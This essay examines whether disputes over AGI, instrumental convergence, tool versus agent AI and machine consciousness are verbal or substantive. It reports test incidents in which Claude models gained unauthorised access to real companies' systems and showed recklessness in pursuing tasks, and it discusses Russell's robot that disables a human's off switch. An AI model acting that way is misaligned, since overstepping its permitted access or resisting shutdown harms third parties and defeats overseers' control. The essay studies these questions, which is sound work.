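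Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and current AI models both qualify because they are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and with unlimited memory it can carry out any computation that any computer can. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

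LeCun answered, also on X, that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything computable, but said they would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations.

He supported this with a calculation about the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as spotting a cat, assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each described by 32 bits, takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits to specify, so brains can perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of those tasks. The exponent in the number of tasks has more than 300,000 digits, compared with sixteen for the exponent in the number of possible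 brains.

The arithmetic is right, but it is a weak objection to Hassabis. Nearly all of those tasks are patternless lists of answers that nobody would ever want, and no machine of feasible size could store even one of them. A brain that could learn every visual task anyone will ever care about would still cover only a tiny share of the total.

### What is left without the word

To apply the three-step test, we bar the words "general", "universal", "intelligence" and "AGI". Without them, LeCun's claim is that people, with limited memory and time, do well at only a tiny fraction of conceivable tasks. Hassabis's claim is that a brain could learn any computable task if those limits were lifted. By the end of the exchange, each man had accepted most of the other's claim, so LeCun was right that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary.

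His forecast about machines doesn't depend on the word. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialised, and preferred "advanced machine intelligence". Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In an interview in May 2025, he said that simply making them bigger would not produce human-level AI. That forecast doesn't contain the word "general", so someone who gave up the word could still deny it.

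A month after the argument, Hassabis and LeCun both spoke in Davos. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that they agreed that language models in their present form would not reach human level. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, expected "Nobel-level" research from AI in several fields within two years. Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. LeCun thought the whole approach was wrong because language models have no "world model" to predict the consequences of an action.

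The gap between Hassabis and LeCun has since widened, mostly because Hassabis shortened his forecast. According to *From "three to five years" to "two to three years"* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site The Paper, he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. LeCun had dismissed people who expected AGI "in a year or two" as completely delusional, and the low end of Hassabis's new forecast is two years.

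LeCun has made a concession too. Park Ji-eun (2026), in a report for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes him as saying in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions. But he also said that AI needs an entirely new kind of system to deal with the physical world, and that it will improve gradually in many fields rather than suddenly become superhuman.

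Hassabis and LeCun therefore predict different things, but they are likely to disagree next about what counts as an LLM. Suppose Google adds long-term memory, continual learning and better planning to its Gemini models, and the result can do everything Hassabis asks of AGI. Hassabis will say that the breakthroughs arrived. LeCun can say that the new system is no longer a language model, so he was right that language models would never be enough. To prevent this, they would have to agree in advance on which changes count as a new approach and on what the system must do. They could use the test proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. If a robot run by a model developed from today's language models could do this reliably by the end of 2029, LeCun would have lost the argument about method. If robots could do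 it only after being trained on video to predict events in an abstract form, as LeCun is trying to do, he would have won that argument, even if Hassabis was right about the date.

The third step is to check whether they would act differently, and they already do. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta and raised $1 billion for his new company, AMI. He also advises researchers not to work on language models, while Hassabis runs one of the largest efforts to develop them. Their December argument was mostly verbal, but they also disagree about which machines will work and how soon, and they are spending a great deal of money on opposing approaches.

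### Seven definitions and a replacement

LeCun and three co-authors soon proposed dropping the term altogether in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They began by mapping the definitions in use along two axes. One separates AI that can already do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. The other runs from every possible task to the tasks that people do or pay for. The definitions describe three kinds of AI: "adaptive generalists" that learn efficiently in open-ended environments, "cognitive mirrors" that match the range of human thought, and "economic engines" that do valuable work.

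The paper then requires a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and rejects seven definitions for failing at least one of these conditions. Five of the seven show how much the meanings differ. They come from OpenAI, Hassabis, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, François Chollet, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

| Who | What the system must do | Main objection of Goldfeder and colleagues |
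|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | The set of tasks to test keeps growing |
| Hassabis | Do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Centred on humans, and leaves out physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Human cognition is not general |
| Chollet | Acquire new skills efficiently | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
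| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Impossible with finite resources |

(OpenAI's wording appears twice in the paper's own list, once under another source, and the authors find a different fault with it each time.)

Goldfeder and colleagues fault four of the seven definitions for inconsistency, because each describes something less than fully general and calls it general. Anyone who holds one of these definitions could meet the objection by changing only the name. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is mere semantics, and reply that semantics are extremely important when a whole field is choosing its goal, since researchers who think humans are general will aim too narrowly at imitating humans. This is a metalinguistic negotiation in Plunkett and Sundell's sense, except that the participants here are aware of it.

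Different definitions of AGI can also make compatible forecasts seem to conflict. In December 2025 Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that a "minimal AGI" able to handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028. A month later his colleague Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, but he meant a system with *all* human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead uses the intelligence of the median human as its standard, and adds that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many tasks. The standard people apply also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini programme, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that if someone had shown him today's models seven years ago, he would probably have called them AGI.

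Goldfeder and colleagues offer superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, as a replacement. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

This measure avoids the argument about whether humans are general. It also emphasizes learning, which is an improvement on counting test scores because a system may do well on a test only because it trained on similar questions. But the measure is incomplete. If one system learns chess in an hour and Portuguese in a year, and another does the reverse, somebody has to decide how much each skill matters before calling either system the faster learner. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't define "utility" and leaves that choice to others. People who disagreed about which tasks AGI had to cover can therefore have the same argument about which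 tasks are useful.

Even with the new term, LeCun and Hassabis will disagree much as before about whether, and when, language models will lead to SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI "doesn't dictate a specific architecture", but that it points towards world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. They acknowledge that language models also use self-supervised learning, so that part of the argument favours neither side.

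Their case against language models relies more on an argument about accumulating errors from LeCun's lectures. If a model has an independent probability *e* of making a mistake at each step, it completes *n* steps without one with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 37% for a thousand steps and less than 0.005% for ten thousand. This is a claim about machines, and a very important one if accurate, but it assumes that any mistake ruins the whole task and that the model never detects one. A model that runs its own code and repairs what fails can make hundreds of errors and still finish the job, which may be part of why LeCun now has to make an exception for software.

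The paper also forecasts that a system that spreads its resources over many tasks will lose to a specialist at each of them, so its slogan is that we shouldn't use one AI to fold both our proteins and our laundry. This forecast doesn't depend on the name, and someone could test it by comparing the best protein-folding program in 2030 with the best all-purpose model. However, Goldfeder and colleagues allow that an all-purpose model might keep up if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. If such a system folded both proteins and laundry better than anything else, its owner would call it general, Goldfeder and colleagues would call it specialised, and they would be arguing about a word again.

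The paper says that much of the wider disagreement about where AI is heading "stems less from evidence than from terminology". That seems too strong, because Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours removing ambiguities from "takeoff" and still expected different things to happen.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

The complaint that no intelligence is general is older than the current models. In 2017 Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He was answering the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that recursive self-improvement would set off an intelligence explosion.

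Chollet argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular situation. He said that a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem in the same way. Chollet also claimed that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, and that most of our ability lies outside our brains, in language, books and tools. He argued that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps with the next, but has advanced at a roughly linear pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He expected any self-improving AI to meet similar bottlenecks.

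Yudkowsky replied that December. He said that the theorem is true but irrelevant, because it averages over worlds with no regularities, and ours is full of them. Humans exploit many more of these regularities than chimpanzees do, and do well at many things their ancestors never attempted. He argued that any argument against general intelligence is flawed if it also implies that humans can't have this advantage. Science has progressed slowly, but the brains doing it have kept the same design, so its pace may be weak evidence about a process that improves the researcher as well as the research.

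Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence is definitional, and his conclusion that an intelligence explosion is implausible doesn't depend on it. An AI that was useless at everything except AI research could still start an explosion if it could design a better AI researcher than itself. A system that could do every human job might run into bottlenecks and never start one, so Chollet and Yudkowsky could agree on a definition of "general" without either changing his forecast.

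The linear pace and the bottlenecks are predictions, and by late 2026 the evidence on them is mixed. Google DeepMind reported steady progress while AI wrote most of its code, which is roughly what Chollet would have expected. Patel describes faster progress at Anthropic, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have expected. Neither case amounts to an explosion or rules one out. Chollet's emphasis on bodies has held up less well, since language models have learned to program without one. But they learned from text that people wrote, which fits his view that much of our intelligence is stored in our civilisation.

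### Pinker and Aaronson on whether superintelligence makes sense

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, debated similar questions on Aaronson's blog. Pinker thought descriptions of AGI were either circular, because they called a system "smarter" than humans without explaining what "smarter" meant, or mystical, because they described an all-purpose power to solve any problem. He thought the idea of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, had the same fault.

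Aaronson described what a machine with general intelligence might do rather than offering a better definition of the term. It might do roughly the work of the greatest scientists, many times faster. This is Yudkowsky's game of taboo, in which people replace a disputed word with a description of what they mean by it, and it is a good answer to the charge that the concept is incoherent. Einstein existed, so a machine that does what he did isn't a contradiction, and neither is a faster one. Such a machine may still be impossible to build, but Pinker would then have to explain why, and the argument would no longer be about whether the concept makes sense.

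Pinker did have reasons of that kind. He doubted that larger language models would be enough, because they had no explicit representation of who did what to whom. He has also argued elsewhere that knowledge comes from experiments, which take time no matter how fast one thinks.

Pinker's prediction about language models looks weak now. A bar exam is largely about who did what to whom, and even LeCun says that current systems can pass it. Pinker could fairly reply that developers have done more than enlarge the models, which are now also trained on problems with checkable answers and use other software as tools. He doubted only that scaling alone would be enough, and nobody has tested that separately. His point about experiments has held up better, partly because it is harder to test. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software, which are also fields where a computer can check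 an answer without waiting for a physical experiment.

Pinker's charge of incoherence, LeCun's "complete BS" and Chollet's "no free lunch" show at most that "general intelligence" is a bad label. To judge whether AI will be dangerous, a reader needs the skeptics' forecasts and an account of what the systems would try to do. LeCun's view that intelligence brings no wish to dominate is a claim about what they would try to do, separate from his objection to the label.

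### When a contract depends on the word

For several years, a good deal of money depended on what "AGI" meant. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording of a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Its charter already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves open which humans, how much work counts as "most", and who decides.

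A 2023 agreement, which the press described in 2024, replaced this with a profit test. OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is absurd as an account of intelligence, because a dull program could pass if it had a monopoly, and a brilliant one would fail if its owners gave it away. It makes more sense as a contract term, because accountants can check a profit and both companies cared about when the investors would get their money.

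In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again. OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified the claim or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have had to choose among the meanings that LeCun and Hassabis were arguing over two months later, even if James had told its members that the answer depended on what they meant by "AGI". Its choice could have ended Microsoft's rights to the methods early.

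The panel no longer has anything to decide. Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in April. It keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. In effect, the companies applied the method of elimination to their own contract. They had been using "AGI" to settle how long Microsoft would keep its rights and how much OpenAI would pay, and they were able to agree on both using dates and a cap instead.

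OpenAI's leaders could then use the word "AGI" more freely. At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects this remark with the definition in the charter. But when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, and Microsoft's lawyers would have had good reason to ask whether Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

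The word "AGI" still has some practical effect because of an older commitment. In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By October, Hassabis was saying that AGI was two to three years away. If OpenAI thought he was right and that DeepMind might get there first, it would have to consider whether the promise applied. If OpenAI's own model had already reached AGI in September, the promise would not apply, because DeepMind could no longer get there first.

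## When skeptics say AI will not want power, is that a claim about words?

Yann LeCun dislikes the term "general intelligence", but he has a separate reason for not fearing AI. He thinks a machine can be very intelligent without wanting to rule anyone. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say that it does not supply the goal. They think people associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors rise to the top of their groups. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They argue that AI never went through natural selection, so it did not need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people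 set for it.

Advocates accept part of this claim. Steven Pinker had already written that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes the point. Advocates worry about intermediate goals. Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would often have reason to acquire more physical resources and eliminate threats to itself, because both would help it calculate more digits. Instrumental convergence is the claim that machines with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with nearly any final goal.

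### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined the argument. Russell co-wrote the leading AI textbook, and Bengio shared a Turing Award with LeCun. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves their comments.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere. The robot needs no hatred, love of power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

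Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off first with probability *p*. A robot that leaves the human alone gets 1 − *p* on average. A robot that presses the button gets 1, which is more whenever *p* is above zero.

Russell correctly called this a simple mathematical observation, but LeCun and Zador had different robots in mind. LeCun said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared the example to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. Zador questioned whether attacking the human is the best plan, since other people might retaliate. We can express both objections in the same notation by subtracting a penalty *c* for harming a person, as LeCun's designer would, and including a probability *q* that someone stops a robot that attacks, as Zador suggests.

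| Version | Leave the human alone | Press the button | The robot presses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's | 1 − *p* | 1 | *p* > 0 |
| With LeCun's penalty | 1 − *p* | 1 − *c* | *c* < *p* |
| With Zador's retaliation | 1 − *p* | 1 − *q* | *q* < *p* |

If *p* is 1%, a penalty worth a fiftieth of a cup of coffee is enough to protect the human, but someone has to think of the penalty first. Zador then suggested that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field round its off switch. That robot harms nobody, incurs no penalty and always gets the coffee, but no one can ever turn it off. Zador meant this as an objection to Russell, who replied that it was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

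Russell had stated the general problem in an earlier reply to skeptics, which MIRI quotes. If a system's objective depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and the rest may include something people care about.

Russell did overstate his case when he told *Vanity Fair* that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. LeCun pointed out that the coffee robot no longer has that reason once it has delivered the coffee. But his point doesn't apply to an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example that another participant, Elliot Olds, had already raised.

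### What LeCun and Russell still disagreed about

To apply the three-step test, we bar the words "want", "drive", "instinct" and "dominate". LeCun's claim then becomes that a machine will not try to control people merely because it is intelligent. Russell never said it would. He claims that a machine may disable whatever could interrupt its task if nothing in its objective counts against doing so. LeCun said he understood this, and he relies on the same mechanism when he says laws lead people to adopt subgoals such as not stealing. This part of the disagreement was verbal, because LeCun and Zador were denying that a machine would have an inborn urge for power, while Russell was describing a step it might take to complete its task.

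LeCun then listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to train small corrections, much as parents educate children. He suggested that the remaining risk was of accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify, and with enough power to threaten humanity's existence.

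That disagreement is substantive. It is mostly about whether designers will give powerful machines bad objectives, whether they will notice when they have, and whether they will still be able to correct the mistake.

Both men's best example was Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and people had taken measures against them. They agreed about what Facebook did but disagreed about whether corrections would keep arriving in time as systems became more powerful. The Facebook case is weak evidence on that question, because a news feed does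 not predict what its engineers will do next.

Bengio, who tried to mediate, suspected that they also differed over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, he said, while Russell would not take that risk with everyone's lives. Neither side adopted that figure. If Bengio was right, Russell and LeCun could agree on every forecast and still recommend different amounts of safety research.

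As a last line of defence, LeCun proposed a second AI built solely to neutralise the first. He said it would win every time with similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio inferred that Russell feared arming machines that could have bad objectives of their own. LeCun said the defensive AIs would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over other AIs. His claim that the second AI would win every time is another forecast, and a very strong one.

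In a later review, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the exchange had realised what they should be debating. He thought the question was how likely it is, given the real world and some view of what objectives a machine will probably have, that seeking power is the best plan or that training will produce it. His complaint seems right. Russell had shown that such a plan can be optimal, and Zador had replied that it usually isn't, comparing it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, but neither estimated how often real machines would be in the robot's position.

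### Two meanings of "tool"

Some skeptics would avoid the problem by building machines without goals. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting this possibility. Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and people had repeatedly asked him to assess the institute.

By Karnofsky's definition, tools and agents both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays the calculation and lets the user decide. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky said that Google Maps has no reason to trick anyone, and that describing such a program as "wanting" something is "a category error".

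Karnofsky was a critic of the institute, but he was more pessimistic about agents than Yudkowsky was. He imagined that the institute had built an extremely powerful agent, had done its best to give it harmless goals, and had asked a hundred of the world's most qualified people to check the reasoning. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. Yudkowsky replied later that year and asked how anyone could know that.

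Karnofsky and Yudkowsky meant different things by "tool". Karnofsky defined it by what happens to the answer, and Yudkowsky was thinking about how the machine finds one. No program can check every possible plan, so a very capable one must select which plans to consider, and its suggestions will depend on how it searches as well as on what its designers told it to score. Yudkowsky also thought that displaying the answer was harder than it sounded, and he called "Just make suggestions" "just more English". If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, the user can't verify that the protein will fold as promised, so the designers must specify what counts as a good explanation. Scoring explanations by how satisfied the user is would reward the machine for pleasing the user rather than informing them.

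Karnofsky and Yudkowsky would still disagree about engineering if neither used the word "tool". Karnofsky thought that designers could get clear explanations of superhuman plans without having the machine optimise anything about the user, and Yudkowsky doubted it. Developers have since trained chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the chatbots tend to flatter users, which gives Yudkowsky's doubt some support.

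The other disagreement was about incentives. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because practically all software could run that way and usually did. Yudkowsky told him to look for counterexamples. Computers reallocate their memory without the user's permission, cars correct skids without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People stay involved only where their advice is worth more than the delay. Karnofsky also answered the argument that developers would build agents to outrace one another. He said anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

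Yudkowsky's forecast about incentives has held up better. By 2026 AI companies were selling agents as ordinary products. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has an automatic mode that lets it act by itself while other software blocks dangerous actions. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic (2026) reviewed in September, Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human intervention. This autonomy came about because customers found it tedious to approve every step, and it didn't take a greedy programmer who ignored conventional wisdom.

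Karnofsky was right, however, that recommending an action and carrying it out can be separated. If a programmer reads a language model's suggested code and decides whether to run it, she is using a tool in his sense. If a second program runs the code and sends the results back to the model, the model and the program together are an agent. He found this separation reassuring, but it also means anyone with a good tool can turn it into an agent with a little extra software. Many people choose not to, including the Google DeepMind engineers who still had a hand in most of the lab's code changes in October 2026.

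Other skeptics use "tool" more loosely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI was answering in 2015, said that with spectacular luck we would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and that robots using it would be "useful tools". A robot that moves about and acts is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but Brooks seems to have meant that it would serve people's purposes and could not be malevolent. A more recent survey of AI experts sorted many of them into two groups, those who see AI as a "controllable tool" and those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent". The adjectives in these labels, rather than the nouns, express the prediction about whether people can control AI.

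### Searle's objection to Bostrom

The philosopher John Searle rejected Bostrom's argument more thoroughly than LeCun or Karnofsky did. Reviewing *Superintelligence* in October 2014, he wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that people design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, but that nothing psychological happens inside them. He concluded that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves.

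Searle was relying on his Chinese room argument of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers make sense to readers outside, but the person understands none of them, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. The question here is only whether Bostrom's argument depends on machines being capable of consciousness.

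Searle expected people to ask why behaviour isn't enough. He replied that it is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess, but that if we fear a "maliciously motivated" superintelligence, the malice has to be real, and it cannot be real without consciousness.

Bostrom's pi calculator removes people because they are in the way, and he hadn't said that it would be malicious. According to MIRI, he also wrote in a footnote that he made no assumption in the book about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", because the question seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where the computer Deep Blue moves the pieces and a captured player is crushed. That player would care how good Deep Blue is at winning, not whether it really plays chess. Real software has also caused harm without malice, as when trading software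 at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012.

The Knight Capital case also fits poorly with a common summary of Searle's position. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers, like any other tool, endanger us only when people misuse them. But nobody at Knight Capital was trying to misuse the software. For the summary to cover this case, "misuse" would have to include every programming error, and then Bostrom could accept the summary too.

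In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants all of Searle's claims about consciousness for the sake of argument. He uses "z-desire", with "z" for zombie, to mean whatever produces the outward signs of a desire without the experience. A chess program that adjusts its evaluation of positions by playing many games against itself may come to favour positions with both rooks on the c-file, though no programmer told it to. It then has a z-desire to put its rooks there, and it moves them just as it would if the desire were real. If a program can form that z-desire unsupervised, Häggström sees no reason why a more powerful one could not form a z-desire to get rid of people. He adds that Searle has admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain, and that behaviour sometimes includes murder.

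Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, says more bluntly that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Chalmers, quoted by a commenter on the forum page *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), avoids the problem by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argues that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

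Bostrom's argument does not depend on a machine having motives in Searle's sense. It requires a machine whose actions keep leading towards some outcome in a wide range of circumstances, including when people try to prevent that outcome. Searle's argument gives no reason to think that such a machine is impossible.

### The best reply on Searle's side

Searle has a better argument than the one about malice. He distinguished two kinds of information in a reply in The New York Review of Books to Luciano Floridi, whose book he had covered in the same review. Information in a conscious mind exists whether or not anyone observes it, while information in a book, a computer or a temperature gauge exists only because conscious people interpret it. The philosopher Colin McGinn (2014) wrote in to agree, and complained that much contemporary talk about computation confuses the two.

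A defender of Searle could say the same about goals. If we know that a person really wants a cup of coffee, we can predict what she will do in new situations. If the café is closed, she will try another, and if someone hides her keys, she will look for them. When we say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, we are only summarising what it has done so far. It won't look for another power supply if somebody unplugs it. If a machine's goals exist only in our descriptions, then an advocate who calls its objective a "goal" and then predicts scheming and resistance is relying on human psychology without having shown that it applies to the machine.

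This is a good objection to a careless version of the risk argument, because calling something a goal is no evidence that the machine will pursue it in new circumstances. But the machine still might. Häggström's chess program already differs from a thermostat in that it finds ways to win from positions nobody has seen before. It never resists unplugging because it searches only chess positions, which don't include its power supply. An AI that plans in the physical world, or on the computers it runs on, could take its own off switch into account. Researchers can test whether it does by putting obstacles between it and the outcome and observing how it responds. Searle and Bostrom could run that experiment together without agreeing on whether the machine has desires.

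### Did Claude want to?

In tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

Observers largely agreed on which systems the models had entered, but described the incidents differently. TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue". An analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objected that it was unclear whether models were really escaping on their own, and Constellation noted that nothing would have happened without prompting. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. This is partly a metalinguistic negotiation in Plunkett and Sundell's sense, because "went rogue" directs attention to how Anthropic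 trains its models, while "operational failure" directs it to whoever set up the test.

Anthropic also had to retract the word "believed". In July it said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it said that the models' own statements were not enough to support so firm a claim.

Researchers then restarted the models from points in the original record, changed the evidence they saw, and watched whether their actions changed. This was more useful than choosing another verb to describe what the models did. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the evidence of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, but it became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These results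 show what each model responds to, and Searle could accept them without granting that either model believes or wants anything.

Both sides of the 2019 exchange can find support here. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. That fits LeCun's view that intelligence brings no urge to dominate. But Anthropic also found what it calls recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which nearly describes Russell's coffee robot. This finding is much weaker evidence for the rest of instrumental convergence, since the assessment does not report that any model accumulated power or resisted shutdown.

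The incidents bear more directly on whether designers notice and correct their mistakes, as LeCun had expected they would. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Its first search for incidents missed one from January, which it found in August. The company has since added monitors and new tests, and its newer models do better. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. LeCun could fairly call this the normal process of fixing a new technology. Russell could reply that the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and that designers might not have that long to correct a more capable machine.

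## Are disputes about machine consciousness and mind uploading verbal, and do they bear on risk?

Anthropic's experiments on Claude measured what the models did and left open whether they experience anything. Some of the oldest arguments about AI concern that question, and they often start from mind uploading: scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Nobody can do this, but people who expect superintelligence have discussed it for decades, partly because some of them hope to survive that way.

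Someone who says "we will be able to upload minds" may be making one, two or all of these claims:

1. A computer could do what a particular person's brain does, so that it would answer questions, make plans and tell jokes much as she would.
2. The resulting program would be conscious.
3. The program would be the same person, and not just someone very like her.

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) separates objections about the computer from objections about identity. To focus on identity, Walker assumes that a scan can capture all the information in a brain and that computers can be conscious.

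Even the second and third claims can differ, with one true and the other false. In *Mind Uploading*, excerpted from his 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would be conscious and have exactly the same kinds of experience. But if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

Suppose a publisher plans to scan the preserved brain of a dead novelist. Leila says the scan will upload the novelist's mind, and Martin says it won't.

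| Question | Leila | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Will the program write the novels she would have written? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it be conscious? | No | No |
| Will it be her? | No | No |
| Will the publisher have uploaded her mind? | Yes | No |

Leila uses "upload" for the first claim alone, and Martin uses it for all three. Their dispute is wholly verbal, but they could argue at length because Martin will think Leila expects the dead woman to wake up, and Leila will think Martin expects the program to write gibberish. A third person who thought the program would be conscious would disagree with both of them, whatever each of them meant by "upload".

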